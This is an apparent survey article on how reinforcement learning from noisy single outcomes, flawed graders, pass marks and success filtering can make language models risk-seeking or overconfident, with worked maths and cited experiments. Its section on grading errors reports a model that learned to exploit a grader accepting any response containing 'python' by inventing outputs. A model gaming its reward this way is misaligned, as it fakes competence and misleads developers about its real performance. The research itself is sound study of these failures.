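# Does reinforcement learning from single noisy outcomes make models risk-seeking or overconfident?

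## Background: noisy outcomes, policy gradients, risk and calibration

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the training algorithm makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely. Each sampled attempt is called a *rollout*. Often the score depends only on how the attempt turned out, in which case it is called an *outcome reward*. The trainer can learn a good deal about an attempt at a school mathematics problem from its outcome. But the outcome of an investment, a laboratory experiment or a forecast depends partly on luck, and the trainer usually sees each outcome only once.

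*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick stocks under these conditions. Each prompt gave the model a daily summary of Chinese financial news and one of fifteen investing styles, such as "turnaround specialist", and asked for a portfolio. In the plainest version of the training, the reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the market index's return. Suppose the model puts everything into a nearly bankrupt retailer, and an unforeseeable takeover bid doubles the price within a week. The reward is large, so the algorithm makes that pick, and the reasoning written before it, more likely next time.

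After training on returns alone, the model earned 37.6% over a four-month Chinese test period, compared with 32.6% for the untrained model. On the US market, which was not used in training, the trained model earned 12.6% and the untrained model 16.9%. A second model rated how well the evidence, reasoning and picks fitted together on the Chinese test, and that rating fell from 0.90 to 0.44 out of 1. The fall in this rating is more reliable than the returns, which cover only four months in two rising markets and so are weak evidence of investing skill.

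Training of this kind could make a model risk-seeking, so that it prefers gambles, or overconfident, so that it writes "95% sure" about things that happen 70% of the time. Either could happen without the other. A model may stake a whole portfolio on a long shot and correctly write that the bet has one chance in five, while another may buy an index fund and declare that it is certain to make money. A reward based on a ten-day return does not depend on any probability the model writes down. But when the stated probability is itself scored, the two problems are connected, because a forecast of 99% is then a larger bet on the outcome than a forecast of 60%.

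### Where the noise comes from

*Outcome noise* is variation in the reward that the model's choices do not explain. In the trading case, it comes from the environment, so the same pick would earn a different reward in a different fortnight. Sun and colleagues write the return as $r = r^* + \xi$, where $r^*$ is the part that the model's reasoning justifies and $\xi$ is zero-mean market noise.

The answers used for training can also be noisy. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, built a set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own rate of "yes", and drew each answer once at that rate. A question whose true probability of "yes" is 0.7 therefore appears in the data only as a 1 or a 0. Their second data set has the same form but uses real biological data on whether disturbing one gene strongly changes a given feature of a cell.

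The remaining source of noise is grader error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies this case for models that learn from automatic checks. A test suite may pass broken code, or a judge model may reject a correct proof. Suppose the grader fails a correct answer with probability $a$ and passes a wrong one with probability $b$, regardless of how the answer is worded. A response with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $b + (1-a-b)p$ on average. If $a+b<1$, this average still rises with $p$, so random errors shrink the gap in average reward between good and bad responses without reversing it. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, because the grader makes the same mistake every time.

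Developers train language models this way in two main settings, which differ in the kind of grader. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program or answer key determines whether a response is correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines the standard reward as 1 for a response that matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual RLHF pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the language model on example responses, then train a reward model on pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred, and finally run reinforcement learning against that reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score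 each time, so its errors tend to be consistent.

A model's stated probability can reflect chance that no knowledge could remove, the model's own ignorance, or both. A mathematics problem has one answer, so a 70% probability that a solution is correct reflects ignorance, and a better model would give a probability close to 0 or 100%. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic questions, chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. With rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a forecaster who knew every rate exactly would call only 75% of the answers correctly on average, and their trained models reached 75%. Stock returns mix chance and ignorance in unknown proportions. A single outcome cannot separate the two. When an event forecast at 70% fails to happen, the forecaster may have lacked information or been unlucky.

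### From an outcome to an update

Most of the algorithms in this field are *policy gradient* methods. They treat the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over responses that depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$, and they move the parameters along

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a sampled response and $R$ is its reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The *baseline* $b$ is typically an estimate of the average reward on that prompt, so $R-b$ estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scores than the model's average. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues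 treat a whole response as one action because the reward arrives only once the text is complete.

The baseline makes the updates less noisy. If all rewards on a prompt lie between 100 and 101, an algorithm without a baseline strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and the useful difference of one point is hard to detect. Subtracting 100.5 leaves only the difference. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this does not change the average update. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so raising some lowers others, and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. The baseline only multiplies this gradient by a constant, so its average contribution is also zero.

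Much the same reasoning applies to luck. If the reward is $R = r^* + \xi$, where $\xi$ averages zero for every response, the noise contributes nothing to the expected update. A lucky rollout can push the model the wrong way, but unlucky repeats of the same choice push it back on average. The noise therefore doesn't systematically push the model towards gambling or certainty. It does increase the variance of the updates, so training needs more samples, and a short run can still end in a bad habit by chance.

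That result depends on two conditions. First, the noise must be drawn afresh each time, since a training run that reuses the same recorded outcomes repeats the same luck. Reusing outcomes may be part of what went wrong in the trading experiment, where all the rewards came from one year of one market. Sun and colleagues describe the model as memorising the stocks that had done well that year. Second, every step from outcome to update must be linear in the outcome. A pass mark violates this condition, as does a filter that keeps only successes, or division by a quantity computed from the outcomes themselves.

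The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function $\hat V$, to predict the reward. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out* (RLOO) instead samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the mean of the others. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step called *spread normalisation* here. GRPO is attractive in practice because it needs no value network, which is typically as large as the model itself (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both spread normalisation and a division by response length.

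The formulas and conclusions about bias below follow Bereket and Leskovec. The last column gives a worked example for a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Method | Advantage of rollout $i$ | Right on average? | Success / each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $r_i - \hat V$ | Yes | 0.60 / −0.40 (if $\hat V = 0.4$) |
| RLOO | $r_i -$ mean of the other rewards | Yes | 1.00 / −0.33 |
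| GRPO | $(r_i - \text{group mean}) / (\text{group standard deviation} + \epsilon)$ | No | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| GRPO without spread normalisation | $r_i - \text{group mean}$ | Yes, up to a constant factor | 0.75 / −0.25 |

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. For groups of four, RLOO and GRPO without spread normalisation always differ by a factor of 4/3, which makes the step slightly longer or shorter. Full GRPO also rescales all the advantages in a group by one factor, but that factor depends on the outcomes. It is 2.31 for this group and 2 for a group with two successes and two failures. Chance therefore affects the update through both the reward and the divisor. Liu and colleagues point out that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and Bereket and Leskovec found that it makes forecasts overconfident.

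PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which limits how far the probability of a response can move in one round of updates. Clipping introduces some bias in principle, but Ahmadian and colleagues saw it take effect less than 5% of the time in their RLHF runs, and Bereket and Leskovec found no effect on calibration even with deliberately tight limits.

The trading experiment used GRPO with spread normalisation. Sun and colleagues attribute its failure to the high variance of market returns. This is plausible, but their set-up cannot separate the effect of that variance from the bias that dividing by the spread introduces.

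### What counts as risk-seeking

Suppose one lottery pays 50 points for certain, and another pays 100 points with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 50. A *risk-neutral* agent is indifferent between them, a *risk-seeking* one takes the gamble, and a *risk-averse* one takes the sure 50. These terms describe a pattern of choices, not what goes on inside the model.

An agent that turns down a guaranteed 45 points for the same gamble may be risk-neutral, since the gamble is worth 50 points on average. To show that an agent is risk-seeking, we have to show that it prefers more variance when the means are equal, or that it accepts a lower mean to get more variance.

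*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard aim of reinforcement learning as maximising the expected cumulative reward. This objective is risk-neutral because it does not include the variance of the reward. Against a baseline of 50, the sure payment always has an advantage of 0, and the gamble has an advantage of +50 or −50 with equal probability, which also averages 0. The objective therefore does not favour any particular mix of the two lotteries, and the mix a model ends up with depends on its earlier tendencies and on chance in sampling. A model that takes the gamble nine times in ten after training may have drifted there.

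By this standard, the trading results do not show that the model is risk-seeking. On the Chinese test, training on returns alone deepened the worst fall in the portfolio's value from 9.8% to 10.9%, but raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of volatility, from 2.79 to 3.03. A risk-neutral investor would accept that trade-off. On the US test, the return and the Sharpe ratio both fell and the worst fall deepened slightly, but a model that had learned to pick the wrong stocks would produce the same pattern whether or not it was risk-seeking.

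### Calibration and scoring rules

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are correct. *Overconfidence* about answers means that confidence exceeds accuracy. For yes-or-no forecasts, overconfidence means that the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

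$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, note that a model can get a low ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which doesn't help the user identify which answers to distrust. They therefore also report AUROC and the Brier score. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and lower is better.

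If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a model that writes 60% on every answer has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that writes 99% on each correct answer and 97% on each wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, because every correct answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one. Its ECE and Brier score are both about 0.38, because the wrong answers also get confidence close to 100%.

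ECE also counts overconfidence and underconfidence together, and it can fall during training just because accuracy rises. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a version that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

ECE and AUROC describe a whole set of predictions. A training reward has to score one prediction against one outcome, and for that purpose a *proper scoring rule* has the property one wants: its expected value is highest when the model states the true probability. The Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, is such a rule. If the event has probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

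$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$
$$=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the part of the loss due to chance, and it remains however much the forecaster knows. It does not depend on $q$, so the best reply is $q=p$. The trainer doesn't need to know $p$, because single outcomes drawn with probability $p$ are enough on average.

The *log score* is $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it does not. It is also proper, and Bereket and Leskovec used it as their reward. The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. If an event forecast at 99% fails to happen, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the log score, where the penalty has no maximum.

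### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All these measures require a number for the model's confidence, and there are three common ways to get one. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. *Verbalised confidence* is a probability the model writes out, such as "80%". *Agreement among samples*, or self-consistency, is the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer, and measuring it takes extra computation. Policy gradient training acts directly on token probabilities, so it can change them even if the model never writes a number.

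Measurements of a model's confidence in the same answer can disagree. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and written confidence of five open models on four question sets fixed, and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, the token probability averaged 0.15 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.73 and was above accuracy in all 20. The evaluator's choice of preceding text can therefore make the same answers look underconfident or overconfident. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it also changed whether token probability or written confidence had the lower ECE.

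Agreement among samples does not reliably show that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement with written confidence for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for written confidence, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

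For models that reason at length before answering, the right confidence also depends on when the model is asked. Finlay and colleagues distinguish confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after it. Before reasoning, the model should state its chance of solving the problem across all the attempts it might make. The share of correct rollouts in a group estimates that chance. After reasoning, it should state the probability that the particular answer it reached is correct. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts should say 50% beforehand, but may be right to say 95% or 5% after working through one attempt.

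## What the reward pays for: averages, pass marks and missing penalties

The claim that fresh outcome noise cancels out of the average update has a short proof, and the proof shows what would break it.

### One outcome per rollout is enough

Suppose a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns a random reward $R$ with mean $\mu(y)$. The trainer samples one response, sees one reward and updates the model. Write $c$ for the baseline. Averaged over the choice of response and the luck in its reward, the update is

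$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,(\mu(y)-c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$
$$=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\mu(y).$$

The first line replaces $R$ with its mean, which is valid because the gradient that multiplies it depends on the response and not on luck. The second line uses the identity $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$ and the fact that the baseline contributes zero on average. The result is the gradient of the model's mean reward, which has no separate term for the reward's variance or the size of the best case. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm.

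Suppose a model chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The model gambles with probability $p$, and its only trainable parameter is the log-odds of gambling. The gradient of the log-probability of its choice is $1-p$ if it gambles and $-p$ if it doesn't, so the expected policy gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gamble's mean reward minus the sure reward, or $p(1-p)(0.4-0.5)$. At $p=0.5$ this is $-0.025$, so training makes the gamble less likely on average.

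Single rollouts look much less orderly. With a baseline of 0.45, the model's average reward, there are three possibilities:

| Event | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Model takes the sure 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Gamble wins | 0.2 | +0.275 |
| Gamble loses | 0.3 | −0.225 |

One rollout in five pushes the model towards the gamble, with an update eleven times the size of the average one. If the gamble instead paid exactly 0.4 every time, every rollout would give a gradient of −0.025. Luck therefore causes all the variation between rollouts but doesn't change the average gradient. The trainer needs about 190 rollouts for the average gradient to have the right sign 98% of the time. A gamble with a 1% chance of paying 40 also has a mean of 0.4 and gives the same expected gradient, but would need more than 12,000 rollouts for the same reliability.

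Mei and colleagues proved that a softmax choice among a fixed list of actions with bounded random rewards does settle on the best one. With a suitably small constant step size, the probability of the action with the highest mean reward tends to 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the proof to any constant step size. Even so, some runs in its simulations were still stuck far from the best reward after a million updates. With four actions, all ten runs converged at each of the two smaller step sizes, but one in ten was stuck at the next size and three in ten at the largest. All four actions had equally noisy rewards, so we can't tell from these simulations whether large steps favour risky actions in particular.

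Both proofs assume that no two actions have the same mean reward, so they don't cover a choice between a gamble and a sure payment of equal average value. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends convergence to policies that compute their preferences linearly from features, provided the features meet certain conditions. None of these results covers a large language model, but the formula for the average update does, because it needs only a policy with a gradient and freshly sampled responses and rewards.

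If the trainer rewards an outcome $X$ with $f(X)$, the same derivation gives the gradient of the mean of $f(X)$. When $f$ is a straight line, this mean is $f$ applied to the mean of $X$, so the spread of outcomes doesn't matter. Spread raises the average reward if $f$ curves upward and lowers it if $f$ curves downward. The algorithm can therefore be risk-neutral about the reward while the model learns to seek or avoid risk in the outcomes the developer cares about. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) deliberately puts a utility function between the reward and the objective. Developers can also do this by accident, through a pass mark or a missing penalty.

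### Pass marks

Suppose each attempt's score follows a normal distribution, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for a score of at least 60 and 0 otherwise. A steady approach with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 passes 2.3% of the time. A volatile approach with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20 passes 22.7% of the time. The volatile approach has a lower average score but gets about ten times the average reward. If a model picks each approach half the time, the expected gradient towards the volatile one is $0.25\times(0.227-0.023)=+0.051$.

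In general, a normal score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ passes a mark $m$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the mean is below the mark, more spread raises the pass rate. When the mean is above the mark, more spread lowers it and the preference reverses. A steady approach with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 passes a mark of 60 in 97.7% of attempts, while a volatile approach with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 20 passes in 77.3%. Training then gives up five points of average score for steadiness. One and the same reward can teach a model to gamble on tasks it usually fails and to play safe on tasks it usually passes.

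Whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the developer values. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats maximising the chance of clearing a threshold as a legitimate objective, different from maximising expected return. If a bridge design must carry a given load, the pass rate may be the right reward. The choice is less obvious in coding. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained on problems with three unit tests each and used the share of tests passed as the reward. Under that reward, a program that always passes two tests scores 0.67, while a strategy that passes all three 30% of the time and none otherwise averages 0.30. An all-or-nothing reward would give them 0 and 0.30. A developer who has no use for a program that fails a test should prefer the all-or-nothing reward, but one who plans to repair the program by hand may prefer to reward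 the share of tests passed.

Collecting more outcomes does not remove the incentive if the trainer applies the pass mark to each score before averaging. The average then converges on the pass rate, and the training signal in favour of the volatile approach becomes clearer. Averaging the scores before applying the mark instead shrinks the spread that the volatile approach benefited from. The table compares the options for the first pair of approaches, assuming that the 16 scores are independent.

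| Reward | Steady approach (mean 50, SD 5) | Volatile approach (mean 45, SD 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 50 | 45 |
| Mark of 60, one score | 0.023 | 0.227 |
| Mark of 60 on each of 16 scores, then averaged | 0.023 | 0.227 |
| Mark of 60 on the average of 16 scores | about 0 | 0.001 |
| Mark of 47.5, one score | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Mark of 47.5 on the average of 16 scores | 0.98 | 0.31 |

With a pass mark of 60, averaging the scores before applying the mark almost eliminates the reward for volatility. It also eliminates nearly all other reward, because neither approach has a mean near 60, so the model has little to learn from. With a pass mark between the two means, averaging first makes the reward a good test of which approach is better. If the developer cares about the average, it is simpler to drop the pass mark and use the score itself as the reward.

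### Missing penalties

Recording losses as zero also rewards variance. Suppose a trading model can take a sure gain of 2%, or a bet that gains 10% with probability 0.3 and loses 10% with probability 0.7. The bet loses 4% on average. But if the trainer records every loss as zero, the bet earns an average reward of 3 points, compared with 2 for the sure gain. A grader that gives zero to both wrong answers and "I don't know" creates the same kind of floor, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

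A ceiling on rewards has the opposite effect to a floor. Take a bet that gains 20% or loses 10% with equal probability, for an average gain of 5%. If the trainer caps gains at 5%, the bet's average reward falls to −2.5%, and training steers the model towards the sure 2%. A developer who clips rewards on both sides to tame outliers applies both a floor and a ceiling, and the net effect depends on which tail is shortened more. Clipping can shrink both rare large wins and rare disasters. On a task with rare disasters, it makes the dangerous choice look better than it is.

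### Random grader error

A grader that errs at random does much less damage, because the average reward is linear in $p$, the probability that the response is correct. With a false negative rate of $a$ and a false positive rate of $b$, the average reward is $b+(1-a-b)p$. If $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, responses that are correct 80% and 30% of the time get average rewards of 0.76 and 0.41. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.35, multiplying it by $J=1-a-b$. If the two error rates are equal, the response more likely to be correct gets the higher average reward only if each rate is below 50%.

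The ranking is only guaranteed to hold among responses that face the same error rates. Suppose the gamble from the first example is an attempt at a hard problem, and the sure 0.5 is a fixed reward that isn't graded. If the grader passes 30% of wrong attempts and never fails a correct one, the attempt's average reward is $0.3+0.7\times0.4=0.58$. Training now favours the attempt, even though $J$ is 0.7, well above zero. False negatives lower the attempt's average reward instead, to 0.28 when $a=0.3$ and $b=0$. Asymmetric error can therefore change how much a model gambles if one of its options isn't graded.

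A narrower gap can slow training even where the ranking survives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy gradient training is slow when the reward gives almost the same score to the responses a model is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of reward noise in an idealised model of GRPO that sorts the responses to a prompt into good and bad. In this model, bad responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change. As long as $J$ is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends, and at $J=0.5$ training takes roughly twice as long as it would without noise.

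This conclusion changes when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as RLHF usually does. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so noise that weakens the reward signal leaves it closer to where it started, even with more training.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory without such a penalty by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

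| False positives ($b$) | False negatives ($a$) | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

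The two graders with $J=0.3$ create the same gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, yet the one with only false negatives did better. A likely reason is that its rewards vary less. At the starting accuracy, the grader with only false positives rewards about 74% of rollouts, more than four in five of them wrong, and its rewards have about five times the variance of the other grader's. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict faster convergence for the grader with only false positives, which did worse.

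### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noisy rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward for every rollout on a random share of the questions. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped, but training collapsed when 50% were flipped.

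These numbers fit the sign rule, since a flip rate of 40% leaves $J=0.2$ and 50% leaves $J=0$. Lv and colleagues give another explanation, that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning that is worth rewarding. To test it, they rewarded the model for using 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining. This weakens the case for noise tolerance. If rewarding phrases alone can take the model to 70%, most of the climb from 5% to 72% under heavy noise requires no information about correctness, so it is poor evidence that the noisy reward taught the model mathematics.

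The results also depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve greatly even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models do not. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

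How errors cluster can matter too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B on coding problems with GRPO and inverted the test results for whole groups of rollouts. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within about one point of clean training up to a 20% flip rate and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so with a flip rate of $q$ the average advantage is exactly $1-2q$ times the clean one. Flipping rollouts separately gives the same average reward but also changes the spread of rewards within the group, which GRPO divides by. At a 10% flip rate, separate flips lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.864, and whole-group flips lowered it to 0.891. Only two runs used separate flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

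In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the conclusion that data quality is secondary. They object that Lv and colleagues flip rewards at random, whereas in practice rewards usually come from a fixed rule that compares the response with a fixed answer key. They rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 16.4% were correct. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers only. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

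For their second test, which used natural errors, Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi explain the conflict between the two sets of results by the kind of noise, and the formula for average reward shows why the kind of noise matters. On a question whose key is wrong, the grader fails every correct answer, so $a=1$ for that question. Any wrong answer that matches the key earns the reward, so $b$ is above zero and $a+b$ exceeds 1. Training therefore pushes the model the wrong way on that question each time it comes up. A favourable error rate across the whole data set can offset this only if what the model learns from correctly labelled questions carries over to the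 mislabelled ones. The problem is worst when the key contains a mistake the model already tends to make, which is how the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment arose.

Grading errors that depend on the wording of a response can do even more harm, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and built specific flaws into an otherwise perfect grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, since the model learned to avoid that format. A grader that accepted near misses stopped progress early. By about step 50 it was passing almost every wrong answer, so the rewards no longer separated good responses from bad.

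The worst case was a grader that accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. This can happen even if the model seldom uses the word at first, so a low grader error rate measured before training offers little protection. When the flaw worked only half the time, according to Gupta and Joshi, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the word gave too small an advantage over an ordinary response.

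## Training on successes and abandoning failures: two opposite biases

Even with an accurate grader, a trainer can bias a model by choosing which outcomes it learns from. Training only on attempts that succeeded hides a gamble's losses from the model, so it can teach the model to gamble. A learner that stops trying an option after a bad result never finds out whether the result was bad luck, so it tends to learn to avoid gambles.

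### Keeping the winners

In *rejection sampling*, the trainer samples many attempts from a model, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. *Expert iteration* repeats this in rounds, each time sampling from the latest model. Either way, the model learns how often each action occurs among the successes. If the model chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the action succeeds with probability $s(a)$, Bayes' rule gives

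$$p(a\mid\text{success})=\frac{\pi(a)\,s(a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,s(a')}.$$

The denominator is the model's average success rate, so an action becomes more common if it succeeds more often than average and less common if it succeeds less often. Suppose a model makes one in five of its attempts with a method that works 60% of the time, and the rest with a method that works 30% of the time. The odds of using the better method start at 1:4 and double each round, to 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and so on, because an attempt with that method is twice as likely to pass the filter. Some attempts with the worse method pass by luck in every round, but the better method still becomes more common.

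Filtering is fairly safe here because the outcome was already pass or fail. Keeping the passes and dropping the failures gives them weights of 1 and 0, just as a pass/fail reward would. The first gradient step on the kept attempts is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step without a baseline, up to a constant factor.

The same multiplication can still make a forecaster overconfident. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model answers "yes" 70% of the time. If the trainer keeps only the forecasts that came true, the kept "yes" answers are 49% of the original answers and the kept "no" answers are 9%, so 84% of the kept answers are "yes". After another round the share is 93%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. "Yes" is the best single answer, but the probability the model gives the "yes" token no longer matches how often the event happens.

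With graded payoffs, the result depends on the return an episode must reach to be kept for training. Suppose a trading model buys an index fund in 95% of episodes and a long shot in 5%. The fund always returns 2%. The long shot gains 20% one time in ten and otherwise loses 5%, for an average loss of 2.5%. If the trainer keeps every episode that made money, long shots make up 0.5% of the kept data. If the trainer keeps only episodes that returned more than 10%, long shots make up all of it, and one round of training teaches the model to buy them consistently. The high threshold works like the pass marks in the previous section, but acts through the choice of data. Keeping the best of several attempts, or weighting attempts by the exponential of their return, also favours actions with more variable returns.

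### Asking for a high return

*Return-conditioned training* keeps every episode, including the failures, and labels each one with its total reward, or return. The model learns to predict the next action from the current situation and the return that followed. The user then asks for a high return, and the model produces actions that were followed by high returns in the data. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of network as a language model.

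Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, gave the clearest early explanation of why this fails when outcomes depend on chance. Their simplest test is a game with three actions, and the training data come from a player who picks each action a third of the time. One action always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that averages −5.

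Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure payment and one third took the second action and won. The model copies these proportions, so it earns on average

$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times 1=-0.17,$$

although it could have had a sure 1 every time. Asking for more makes things worse. Only the third action can produce its own winning payoff, so a model asked for that payoff always takes the third action and averages −5.

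More data doesn't help, because the model has made no estimation error. A third of the episodes that earned 1 did come from a gamble, and a larger data set only makes the estimate of that fraction more precise. Paster and colleagues confirmed this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where training the return-conditioned model on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve it.

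They also proved which goals such a model can reach reliably. Let $\tau$ be an episode, $I(\tau)$ a statistic of it such as its return, and $z$ the value the user asks for. Assume the model has learned the exact frequency of each action, given the history so far and $I(\tau)=z$. It then reaches $z$ every time if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z),$$

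where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states and actions. In words, knowing that an episode reached the goal must not help anyone predict how the environment responded to the actions. The gambling game breaks this condition. The second action wins half the time overall, but it wins every time among the episodes that earned 1.

An earlier version of the proof used only the current state and action. Another research group found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires a model that uses the whole history. Paster and colleagues report that models without the whole history also work well in practice.

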